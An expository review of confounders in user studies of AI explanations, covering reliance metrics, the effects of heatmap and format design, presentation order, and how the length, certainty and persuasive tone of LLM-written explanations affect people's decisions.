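# Confounders and Costs in User Studies of AI Explanations

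## What a user study of explanations measures

A user study of AI explanations is an experiment in which people work with an AI system's outputs, with or without explanations, while researchers record what difference the explanations make. An explanation is information that accompanies an output and is meant to give the reason the system produced it. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have put far more effort into explanation methods, the procedures that generate explanations, than into testing them on people. For the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method and 11% included a user study. The classification was rough (the model agreed with the researchers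 on 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand), and the sample leaves out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

### An imagined loan experiment

Suppose researchers want to know whether explanations help people judge loan applications. They collect 20 old applications for which they already know the right decision, and a system recommends approval or denial for each. One group of participants sees the recommendation alone. The other group also sees a panel below it with the system's reasons. Each version of the experiment is called a condition, and each application is called an item.

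If the second group judges better, the reasons in the panel may be the cause, but so may the panel's other features. It fills half the screen, takes time to read and looks like careful work, and any of these could have made participants slow down or defer. Such a factor is called a confounder, meaning that it differs between conditions, or interacts with them, and could produce the result that researchers credit to the explanation.

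Published studies have confounders too, some of them obvious. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of AI help on RAVEN matrices, visual puzzles in which the solver works out a missing panel. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, supplied the predictions in the condition with written explanations, while a different model, DCNet, supplied them in the condition with heatmaps. Participants who saw predictions alone got an equal mix from the two. The researchers picked puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten in every condition, which rules out a difference in accuracy. But two models with the same accuracy can still fail in different ways, and a person may find one model's failures easier to spot.

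The loan experiment has a between-subjects design, in which each participant works in only one condition. In a within-subjects design, every participant goes through all the conditions, for example ten applications with explanations and ten without. Each person serves as their own comparison, so the study needs fewer people, but participants carry what they learn in one condition into the next. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies and found that slightly more than 55% used between-subjects designs, around 30% used within-subjects designs and about 15% mixed the two. Within-subjects designs are popular where participants are scarce, as in one surveyed study with five radiologists.

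The panel could show several kinds of explanation. A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For example, income might count for approval and a missed payment against it. A feature attribution drawn as a heatmap over an image is a saliency map. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have altered the output, such as a slightly higher income. An example-based explanation puts similar past cases next to the current one. Narrative text gives the reasons in prose, and a prompted language model now often writes it. Feature attributions, from methods such as SHAP and LIME, were the most common kind in the survey by Rong and colleagues.

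### Three tasks

In forward simulation, participants predict what the AI system will output. For example, they might see a loan application with an explanation and say whether the system will approve it, regardless of whether it should. Success shows that participants could predict the system's outputs on these items, but not that they could tell a good recommendation from a bad one. A comparison with a group that had no explanation shows how much the explanation improved predictions. Participants can also score well with little understanding of the system. If the system is right nine times in ten, a participant who knows lending and ignores the explanation will predict most of its outputs by judging the applications well. A narrative explanation that ends with "the risk is too high" reveals the output. For models too complex to simulate mentally, Rong and colleagues list easier related tasks,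 such as picking which of several items gets the highest score or naming the features that the model uses.

Another task is to pick the better of two models. Participants see explanations from both and choose the one they expect to do better on new cases. Suppose one loan system relies on income and payment history, and the other on the applicant's postcode. Someone who picks the first has learned something from the explanations that a good accuracy score on old data could have hidden. Such explanations are useful to a developer or an auditor, but the result is weak evidence that they would help a loan officer, who has one system and decides about one applicant at a time. The result also depends heavily on how obvious the flaw is, which researchers control by choosing the two models. In a similar task, participants look for faults in a single model, and researchers count the bugs they find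 or the share of people who notice a particular bias.

In the third task, deciding with AI advice, participants make the decision themselves and researchers compare it with the right answer, as in the loan experiment. This is closest to what most people would mean by an explanation "helping", but a better score does not show that participants understood the system, and researchers have to compare the explanation's effect with that of the prediction alone. Cohen and colleagues separated the effects of the prediction and the explanation in a study with 27 people, who answered each puzzle unaided, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% and then to 48.8%. Confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the prediction (3.66 to 3.61) and rose to 3.81 after the explanation. Anyone who compared only the first and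 last stages would have attributed a gain of almost twelve points to the explanation, although accuracy had already risen by that much before participants saw it.

That design has its own weakness, because participants had committed to an answer twice before they saw the explanation. A second study avoided this by assigning each of 100 people to a single condition. The group without AI help got 24.6% of the puzzles right. The four groups with AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5% right and did not differ significantly from one another. But each group had only 20 people, so the study had little statistical power (the probability of detecting an effect that exists) except for large differences.

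### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed a classification of evaluations that the field still uses. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, or a shortened part of that task. Here they recommend a demanding baseline, which is how well explanations written by people help other people do the same task. Human-grounded evaluation keeps the essence of the task but simplifies it so that lay people can take part. Examples include forward simulation and asking people which of two explanations they find better. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and instead computes a formal measure that stands in for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate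 once experiments with people have validated the kind of model being evaluated.

The imagined experiment would be at the first level if the participants were loan officers and at the second if they were recruited online. Most studies of AI advice are at the second level. Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* that this research largely neglects realistic decision scenarios.

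### Accuracy, reliance and trust

Whatever the level, researchers must choose what to measure. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. Reliance is following the AI's output in one's own decision. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) defines over-reliance as following incorrect advice and under-reliance as not following correct advice.

Self-reported trust is measured by participants' questionnaire ratings of statements like "I trust the system's recommendation". Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, treat trust as an attitude towards the whole system that is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. For example, a loan officer short of time may follow a system she distrusts. Some outcomes with "reliance" in their name are also self-reported. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a dashboard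 with a conversational assistant, reports "intended reliance", participants' stated willingness to rely on the system in later tasks.

The table below shows one participant from each condition of the loan experiment across the 20 applications. The system is right on 14 of them and wrong on 6. The numbers are invented.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations followed (of 14) | 10 | 13 |
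| Wrong recommendations followed (of 6) | 2 | 5 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden (of 6) | 4 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 14/20 = 70% | 14/20 = 70% |
| Reliance | 12/20 = 60% | 18/20 = 90% |
| Over-reliance | 2/6 = 33% | 5/6 = 83% |
| Under-reliance | 4/14 = 29% | 1/14 = 7% |

With only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision. The number of correct decisions is therefore the correct recommendations followed plus the wrong ones overridden, which is 10 + 4 = 14 in the first column and 13 + 1 = 14 in the second. The participant with the explanation gained three correct decisions by following good advice more often and lost three by following bad advice more often. A reader who saw only the accuracy figures would conclude that the explanation had no effect. The system alone would also have scored 70%, so neither participant improved on it. Schoeffer and colleagues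 reserve the word complementarity for cases where a person's involvement raises decision quality above what the AI achieves alone.

Accuracy can also rise because people follow more recommendations, even if they get no better at telling good advice from bad. Someone who tosses a coin over every recommendation will, on average, follow 7 of the 14 correct ones and override 3 of the 6 wrong ones, making 10 right decisions. If an explanation persuades the same person to follow every recommendation, the score rises to 14, a gain of 20 percentage points. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance as just the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and they calculate separately what the person loses by failing to tell cases apart.

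Reliance, or how often people follow the AI, is also a poor guide by itself to how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a case where the AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they override only wrong recommendations, but 33.3% if they override only correct ones.

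Cohen and colleagues report separately how often people followed the AI's correct predictions and how often they corrected its wrong ones. On the RAVEN puzzles, people with written explanations followed 84.2% of the correct predictions and corrected 16.2% of the wrong ones, while people who saw the model's probabilities followed 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. The gap in corrections narrowly missed statistical significance, and overall accuracy appears to differ little, at about 57% and 60.5%. On verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, explanations written by a language model raised the share of correct predictions that people followed from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of wrong ones they corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the 60% that the AI managed alone. Designers of explanations hope for this pattern, but there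 were again 20 people per condition, and the paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrections, so one of the two is probably an error.

### One name for several measures

The loan table does not show whether a participant followed the system or would have made the same decision anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's initial decision matches the advice. Many researchers therefore use a sequential procedure, in which participants answer first, then see the advice, then give a final answer. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to show the advice from the start, because many real decisions have no separate step before the advice and because people may cling to their first answer.

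*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how studies measure whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The review includes 22 studies from 729 search results, and 20 of the 22 used a sequential procedure at least in part. The studies shared no standard set of outcomes.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose the participant with explanations had also given first answers. On the 14 applications where the system was right, her first answer was right on 9 and wrong on 5, and she switched to the right answer on 4 of those 5. On the 6 where the system was wrong, she first made the same mistake on 3 and was right on the other 3, but switched to the wrong answer on 2 of those. Her first answer therefore differed from the system's on 8 applications, 5 where it was right and 3 where it was wrong.

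| Measure | Studies using it (of 22) | Her result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16 | 14/20 = 70% |
| Over-reliance | 13 | 5/6 = 83% or 2/8 = 25% |
| Relative AI reliance: wrong first answers she changed after right advice | 10 | 4/5 = 80% |
| Relative self-reliance: right first answers she kept against wrong advice | 9 | 1/3 = 33% |
| Agreement fraction: final decisions that match the AI | 8 | 18/20 = 90% |
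| Switch fraction: disagreements on which she moved to the AI's answer | 8 | 6/8 = 75% |
| Under-reliance | 8 | 1/14 = 7% or 1/8 = 13% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 | 5/8 = 63% |

Over-reliance and under-reliance have two results each because their definitions vary, even within the review. Its main text defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, which gives 83%. Its appendix counts only changes from a right answer to a wrong one, as a share of all initial disagreements, which gives 25%. When the decision is a number, such as an interest rate, studies can also measure weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two.

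Researchers also label the same behavior differently. Raees and Papangelis sort the studies into three schools. When an officer starts out wrong, gets right advice and switches to it, one school calls this "appropriate reliance", another "correct AI reliance" and the third "beneficial over-reliance". There is also no single threshold for too much reliance, and *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* lists three that researchers might apply. The participant above accepted 90% of the recommendations from a system that is right 70% of the time, so she relied on it too much by the first criterion, acceptance above the system's accuracy. By the second she did not, because she accepted wrong recommendations less often than correct ones (83% against 93%). The third criterion covers only cases where she initially disagreed with the system. She did not rely on it too much by this criterion either, because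 she gave up a right answer for wrong advice less often than a wrong answer for right advice (67% against 80%).

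## Effects of layout and visual display

Suppose a feature attribution in the loan experiment gives an applicant's missed payment a high score. The panel's designer can shade the mention of the missed payment in the application, draw a long bar beside it or write a sentence about it. The score is the same in each case, but participants may judge differently how much the missed payment mattered.

### Heatmaps over text

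In a heatmap over text, a stronger color behind a word stands for a higher score. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people read the colors that way. The researchers showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews, with the words shaded in different strengths of red, and presented the shading as explanations from a model that classifies reviews by sentiment. For one word per sentence, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought it was to the model. There was no model, and the researchers chose the shades at random for each participant, so someone who went by color alone would rate long and short words the same on average.

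The researchers also shuffled the sentences for each participant and used a fixed-width font, so that the colored area was proportional to the number of letters. They did not alter the other properties of the words and sentences. They then used a regression model of the 7,500 ratings to estimate the effect of each property with the others held constant, while accounting for participants who generally rate high or low.

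Color had by far the largest effect on ratings, so participants did read the heatmap, but other factors also shifted their ratings. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger colored area behind longer words. The same shade got a lower rating in longer sentences and when other words in the sentence had stronger shades, which suggests that participants judged the colors relative to one another. One participant described counting four levels of highlighting and rating each word by its place among them. Ratings also rose gradually over the 150 sentences. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings, apparently because participants confused a word's importance to the model with the importance they would have given it themselves. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they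 could not see why it would be important.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking system, and then with 60 people and real scores from integrated gradients, a common feature attribution method. The table shows which factors had a significant effect on the ratings.

| Factor | English, random colors | German, random colors | English, real scores |
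|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of color | yes | yes | yes |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| Sentence's place in the session | yes | yes | no |
| Rank of the color within the sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Sentiment of the word | yes | not tested | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes |
| Word's position in the sentence | no | yes | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no |
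| Grammatical role | no | yes | no |

Word length was the only factor besides color that affected ratings in every experiment. The experiment with real scores was less likely to detect small effects, because only a third of its 9,000 ratings came from ordinary heatmaps. The practical size of the distortions is hard to judge because the paper reports them on the regression model's internal scale, not in rating points.

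The researchers tested two corrections with the other two thirds of those ratings. For the first, they used the regression model to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, and weakened or strengthened the colors to compensate. This removed the drift over the session but replaced the word-length bias with a different one that Schuff and colleagues consider equally distorting. The second correction, a bar chart that gives every word the same drawing space whatever its length, removed the word-length bias. Most of the other distortions remained under both corrections.

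Participants also gave lower importance ratings overall with bars, and higher ones with corrected colors, than with ordinary heatmaps. If a study showed one method's scores as bars and another's as a heatmap, participants could rate them differently even if the scores were identical.

The color of one word in a heatmap can change how important a neighboring word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* by asking people to rate the importance of words in 150 sentences from Wikipedia. The colors were random for 64 people and showed SHAP scores for another 36. With random colors, a more strongly colored word on the left raised the rating of a moderately colored word if the two formed a phrase such as "New York". If they did not form a phrase, a more strongly colored neighbor on either side lowered the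 rating. With SHAP scores, the effects came from the word on the right within a phrase, which raised some ratings and lowered others.

The evidence for neighbor effects is weaker than the evidence for word-length effects. Two of the three significant neighbor effects with random colors had p-values just below 0.05, and the pattern changed with the source of the scores. Jacovi and colleagues present the result as proof that such effects exist in one common setting, and advise designers to check their own settings. Both of their experiments reproduced the effects of word length and of a sentence's position in the session. Participants in these heatmap experiments did not have to make decisions, so it is still unknown how often misreading a color leads to a worse decision.

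### Text, charts, tables and graphs

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) varied both the method and the format of explanations for QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. Both methods compare the patient with a healthy 40-year-old. Occlusion-1 sets one feature, such as difficulty swallowing, back to its healthy value and measures how far the predicted risk falls. SHAP makes the same change under many combinations of the other features and takes a weighted average, which is harder to put into words. All participants saw SHAP scores as a bar chart. Half also saw Occlusion-1 scores as a bar chart, and the other half saw them as a list of sentences. The participants, 94 members of the general public and 69 medical students, each judged explanations for four invented patients.

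Participants in both samples felt they understood Occlusion-1, the simpler method, better than SHAP, as the researchers had expected. In the public sample, this advantage came from the text format. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated their understanding at 5.62 for SHAP charts, 5.49 for Occlusion-1 charts and 6.55 for Occlusion-1 text. The difference between the two Occlusion-1 formats was significant but imprecisely estimated (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.94 points). The medical students rated Occlusion-1 similarly as a chart (6.81) and as text (6.73), and both above the SHAP chart (6.18), although only the text's advantage over the SHAP chart was significant. For these students, the method may have mattered more than the format.

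Rago and colleagues tested participants' actual understanding by asking them to pick the correct definition of the percentages from four options. Neither sample did better with Occlusion-1 than with SHAP. Only the medical students did reliably better than guessing, and only with Occlusion-1. The analysis pooled the text and chart formats of Occlusion-1, so it cannot show whether people who read text understood more or only felt that they did. The public trusted Occlusion-1 text more than SHAP charts (by 0.46 points), and the students trusted Occlusion-1 charts more than SHAP charts (by 0.57 points), but neither sample showed a significant difference in trust between text and charts for the same Occlusion-1 scores.

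Rago and colleagues cite an experiment by Szymanski and colleagues in which lay users preferred visual explanations to textual ones but often misinterpreted the visual ones.

Tables and graphs can also convey similar information. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022) used both to explain a model's confidence in its predictions. The table listed altered versions of a person's details with the resulting confidence scores, and the graph plotted the confidence score against the values of one feature. Ninety crowdworkers worked with a model that predicts income, and another 90 with a model that predicts which employees will leave. In each group, 30 people got the table, 30 got the graph and 30 got no explanation. All participants then had to pick which of three people the model would be most confident about.

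Both formats clearly improved the answers. The paper's effect size runs from 0, when two groups score alike, to 1, when everyone in one group outscores everyone in the other. Compared with no explanation, the effect size for the income model was 0.41 with the table and 0.62 with the graph, and for the employee model it was 0.85 and 0.87. The graph group did not do significantly better than the table group with either model (0.23 and 0.03). But a study with 30 people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so the graph could still be moderately better than the table.

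The graph appeared to raise trust more than the table did for the income model (0.26), but the difference was not significant for the employee model. The income result is doubtful. Le and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for a smaller trust effect (0.21) compared with the group that had no explanation. With 30 people per group, an effect of that size should give a p-value of about 0.16. The analysis probably treated each person's eight trust ratings as coming from eight different people, which makes chance differences look significant. The table and graph also differed slightly in content, because the table could change several features at once while the graph showed one feature across its whole range.

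VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, kept the content constant across formats and had a larger sample. Their 252 participants, recruited online, played loan applicants whom a model had rejected. Some saw a counterfactual with exact values that would have led to approval, such as an income of $854, and others saw ranges, such as $412 to $1,013. The researchers presented each type as a table of numbers, as a sentence or on number lines, with the same color code and feature order. Each participant saw one of these six combinations. Twelve questions tested whether participants understood which changes would get an application approved, whether a new application would succeed, and which detail of an approved application was closest to a value that would get it rejected.

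Participants given ranges answered an average of 9.24 of the twelve questions correctly, compared with 5.46 for those given exact values. The choice between ranges and exact values accounted for 47% of the variation in scores that the other factors left unexplained, while format accounted for 0.2%. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were 22 times as likely if format had no effect as if it had one. Format also had no significant effect on felt understanding or trust. Ranges raised felt understanding from 13.5 to 18.3 out of 25 and raised trust a little.

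Format did affect speed. People with number lines finished the questions in 6.0 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 minutes for people with sentences. Ranges made participants more confident in their answers than exact values did when shown in tables or sentences, but not on number lines. If VanNostrand and colleagues had used only number lines, they would have concluded that ranges don't affect confidence.

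This study provides the best evidence of the three on tested understanding, and it suggests that content matters more than format. It may understate the effect of format in ordinary use, however, because the researchers first trained participants to read the version they would get. People who see an unfamiliar chart without instruction could have more trouble with it. None of the three studies tested whether a format leads to better decisions with AI advice.

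### Order of presentation

The order of the items is also part of the display. If participants in a study like that of Schuff and colleagues saw all of method A's heatmaps before method B's, the upward drift in ratings would favor B. Researchers can prevent this by shuffling the items or having half the participants start with B.

The order in which people see a system's successes and mistakes could also matter. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) describe conflicting earlier results in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*. Nourani and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw a system succeed early later over-relied on it and made more mistakes, while people who saw it fail early underestimated it. Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) found no effect of order on trust.

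Pesenti and colleagues ran two larger experiments. In the first, 359 people each looked at 40 blurred photographs, each with a box marking where a system had supposedly found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. All groups saw the same photographs, and the box was right on 60% of them in every group. For one group, accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for the third it stayed at 60%.

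The order made little difference. Participants' own boxes covered an average of 75% or 76% of the correct area in every group. The clearest effect was on hard photographs where the system's box was wrong. Participants' final boxes overlapped with the system's by 19% in the group that saw most of the errors early and by 24% in the other two. Early errors seem to have made people slightly less willing to follow the system when they were unsure. Average ratings of the system's accuracy and trustworthiness were between 3.06 and 3.13 on a seven-point scale in all three groups.

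In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the researchers had updated the system between sessions. The system's accuracy in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group, and the second session was the same for everyone. In the second session, the groups did not differ significantly in how much they agreed with the system or how they rated it, and their own boxes were equally accurate overall (78%).

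Both experiments had enough participants to detect small-to-medium effects, so they are good evidence that order matters little in this kind of task. They do not rule out the larger effects that Nourani and colleagues found, because participants in that study chose which items to inspect and could not correct the system. People in the face task could also verify most boxes by looking. A loan officer cannot see whether an applicant will repay, so she may rely more on her memory of the system's record. Shuffling the items is easy, so there is little reason to risk an order effect.

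### Separating the method from the format

Explanation methods often have a distinctive visual style. Grad-CAM, which produces saliency maps for image classifiers, gives smooth patches of color, while LIME colors whole blocks of pixels and looks coarser. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) had crowdworkers rate saliency maps of cats and dogs from 1 to 10 for how well they explained the classification. LIME's maps got lower ratings. The ratings also did not match a separate measure of quality, which compared each map with the areas that ten other people had marked as important.

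Mohseni and colleagues read this as a sign of bias toward the maps' appearance. That is plausible, but the two methods also colored different parts of the images. In the same study, people minded a map that missed part of the animal more than one that colored the background. Two maps with the same total error could therefore get different ratings because of what they covered. To separate this effect from that of appearance, the researchers would have had to draw each method's scores in both styles.

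A study that shows method A as a heatmap and method B as text confounds method with format. If participants do better with B, the reason may be the method, the format, or the particular combination of the two. No statistical adjustment can separate these explanations, because no participant saw A as text or B as a heatmap. Recruiting more participants would only make the estimate of the combined difference more precise.

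A crossed design solves this by showing every method in every format. With two methods and two formats, that requires four conditions, and Rago and colleagues had three. The table shows how participants in the public sample rated their own understanding.

| | Bar chart | Text |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5.62 | not tested |
| Occlusion-1 | 5.49 | 6.55 |

If the study had included only the SHAP chart and the Occlusion-1 text, the text would have been rated 0.93 points higher, and the researchers might have credited the simpler method. The third condition, an Occlusion-1 chart, shows that this difference combines a change of −0.13 from switching methods while keeping the chart and a change of +1.06 from switching to text while keeping Occlusion-1.

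The missing condition, SHAP with text, would show whether text helps SHAP as well. If it had scored 6.70 (an invented figure), text would have added 1.08 points for SHAP and 1.06 for Occlusion-1, and the method would hardly matter in either format. If it had scored 5.00 (also invented), text would have lowered SHAP's rating by 0.62, and the effect of text would differ between the methods by 1.06 − (−0.62) = 1.68 points. This difference, called an interaction, would mean that Occlusion-1 is the better choice only when the explanation is in text.

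Rago and colleagues left out a text version of SHAP because they saw no way to phrase it that was both faithful and easy to follow. Some methods may not fit some formats, but the SHAP chart already came with a written note on how to read the percentages, and they could have put the same note above a plain list of those percentages.

A crossed design tests every explanation method in every format, so the number of conditions is the number of methods times the number of formats. Five methods in three formats require 15 conditions instead of the five needed with one format, plus one more if the study includes a group that sees only the prediction. In a between-subjects design, each added condition also requires its own participants.

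A cheaper solution is to show all methods in the same format, as Dinu and colleagues did with identical bar charts. This removes the most obvious confounder without adding conditions, but the result may hold only for that format. A shared format can also favor one method. For example, on a text heatmap, a method that gives high scores to long words will seem to mark more words as important than one that gives the same scores to short words. Researchers with a limited budget could compare five methods in one format and repeat only the two most interesting ones in a second. This takes seven conditions instead of ten and still lets them check whether the ranking of those two depends on the format.

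## Effects of wording, length and tone

Two written explanations in the same format can state the same fact in different ways. In the loan experiment, the text below a recommendation to deny could read "The applicant missed a payment in March", "The missed payment in March makes this loan a clear risk" or "The missed payment in March may be a warning sign". The recommendation and the reason are the same in all three. A loan officer usually cannot see how certain the system is, so she has to guess from the text. A firm tone or a long, careful-looking paragraph may convince her that the recommendation is right.

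Wording is harder to control now that language models write many of the explanations that researchers test. When researchers change the prompt to get a shorter or more confident explanation, the model may also change its reasons, their order or even its answer.

### Expressed certainty and length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the tone and length of explanations while keeping each answer fixed. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from a range of academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each model then explained its answers in nine versions, which combined three levels of confidence (not sure, somewhat sure or sure) with a long explanation, a short one or no reasons. The long versions had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short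 ones 24 to 34. The versions without reasons, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", had about 9 words.

Each of the 179 participants saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that the model's answer to each was correct. A participant saw each question in only one of the nine versions, but across participants every question appeared about equally often in each version. Differences between versions therefore could not result from some versions having easier questions.

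Participants were more confident in an answer when the model claimed to be more certain. For each step up in certainty, and for each of the three models, the data were more than 100 times as likely if tone mattered as if it did not. Length also raised confidence. The data favored a difference between long and short explanations by a factor of 25, and between short explanations and none by more than 100. (These factors give the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.)

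Greater confidence would be useful if it went mainly to the correct answers. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a participant was more confident in a randomly chosen answer that the model got right than in one that it got wrong. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If longer explanations add ten points of confidence to every answer, AUC stays the same, because the order of the answers does not change. The extra text made people more confident in both right and wrong answers. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons at all, and the data were about four times as likely if the two did not differ as if they did.

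These participants could rarely check the reasons they read. In the multiple-choice experiments they also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. A reader who can check the reasons, such as a physicist reading about physics, might get more out of a long explanation. The researchers also assigned the tone without regard to how certain the model was, so a participant who believed "I am sure" was following a signal unrelated to accuracy. This mismatch may have hidden a small benefit of length. In a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, AUC was somewhat higher, at 0.59 to 0.60.

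Tone and content were not fully separate either. Models prompted to sound unsure often added reasons for doubt. One question was what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 wrote in its short, somewhat sure version that the carts move at the same velocity because they are stuck together. It wrote in its short, unsure version that their velocities may differ before and after the collision. A reader who trusted the unsure version less may have been responding to its weaker argument. The versions without reasons avoid this problem because they differ only in stated certainty, but the reported tests of tone combine all three lengths.

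### A possible advantage of medium length

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, found that length affected how well people told correct outputs from incorrect ones. They asked 24 professionals to judge 15 outputs from GPT-5 on questions adapted from the Watson-Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. One question asks whether a statement about free speech depends on a particular assumption. Each output was 42 to 150 words long and contained a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight outputs were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had put an error in the conclusion but left the analysis intact. After the experiment, they divided the outputs into thirds by length.

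Participants noticed an estimated 54% of wrong outputs at medium length, compared with 25% of short ones and 31% of long ones. The table shows the share of outputs that participants accepted as correct, converted from the paper's estimates.

| Length | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.5% | 75.5% | −4.0 points |
| Medium | 81.1% | 45.8% | 35.3 points |
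| Long | 79.5% | 69.3% | 10.2 points |

With medium-length outputs, participants accepted more correct outputs and fewer wrong ones. Greater skepticism alone would have made them accept fewer of both.

The difference in tasks could explain why this result differs from those of Steyvers and colleagues. Readers could find the error in the GPT-5 outputs from the text alone, because the conclusion contradicted the analysis above it. One participant wrote that the breakdown seemed fine "but then there is a switch at the end". A very short analysis may offer too little to compare with the conclusion, and a long one may tire the reader. By contrast, someone who does not know the answer to a trivia question has nothing to compare the explanation with, however long it is.

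The studies also compared different lengths and used different measures. The medium outputs were around 70 words, between the short and long versions from GPT-3.5 (34 and 115 words) and GPT-4o (24 and 95 words). The AUC comparison covered only the longest explanations and those without reasons, so it could have missed a peak in the middle. A yes-or-no judgment depends on how much confidence a person requires before accepting an answer, while AUC depends only on how they rank answers by confidence.

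But length may not have caused the medium-length advantage. Each question had only one output, so no question appeared at more than one length. The three length groups had just over two wrong outputs each on average (seven in total), so one obvious contradiction among the medium-length outputs could account for much of the difference. The statistical model allowed for differences in difficulty between questions, but with so few questions it could not reliably separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals for the chance of noticing an error of 36% to 71% for medium-length outputs and 17% to 49% for long ones.

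The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues is better evidence about length because it used more than 300 questions per model and rotated each question through all the versions. Its result should carry more weight for readers who cannot check the content. It is still unclear whether medium length helps readers find contradictions. Friedman and colleagues suggest a follow-up with outputs of 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information. The follow-up would also need to present every question at all three lengths.

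### Neutral and persuasive narratives

Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether a more persuasive style changes people's decisions. Half of their 320 participants judged whether people in US census data earned more than about $108,000 a year in today's money, and the other half judged whether students would pass a class. GPT-4o supplied a prediction for each case. Each task had four groups of 40 people. One group saw only the prediction, and the other three also saw a narrative explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style, with one style per group.

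Participants did six practice cases and then 20 test cases. For each one they made a decision, rated their confidence and found out whether they were right. The feedback may have weakened any effect of wording, because participants could learn how often the predictions were wrong and rely on that instead of the style.

The prompts described each case in identical words and differed only in the final instruction. The neutral prompt asked for an explanation, the mild one for "a persuasive style" and the extreme one for "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". A different prompt can also change the prediction, so the researchers used only cases where all three prompts produced the same prediction. This was true of 56 of 58 census cases and 55 of 58 student cases. The three sets of explanations also had similar average word counts and reading levels.

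One census case was a 28-year-old executive who worked 28 hours a week. The neutral explanation described this as less than full-time, but cited the bonuses and stock options that executives often receive. The extreme one called her hours "a strategic choice" and described her as wielding her degree "like a sword of triumph".

The researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy, but neither prediction held. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four explanation conditions (p = 0.44), and the type of explanation accounted for only about 1% of the variation in accuracy that other factors left unexplained. With 80 people per condition across the two tasks, the study could have missed a small difference. The relationship between participants' confidence and their accuracy also did not clearly change with the explanations.

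Reliance differed between conditions (p = 0.03). Participants followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. Reliance was also higher with mild persuasion, but the difference narrowly missed significance, and reliance seemed to drop again with extreme persuasion. The paper reports no significant difference in reliance between any two of the narrative styles. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that adding a narrative increases reliance, but little evidence that the narrative's tone affects it.

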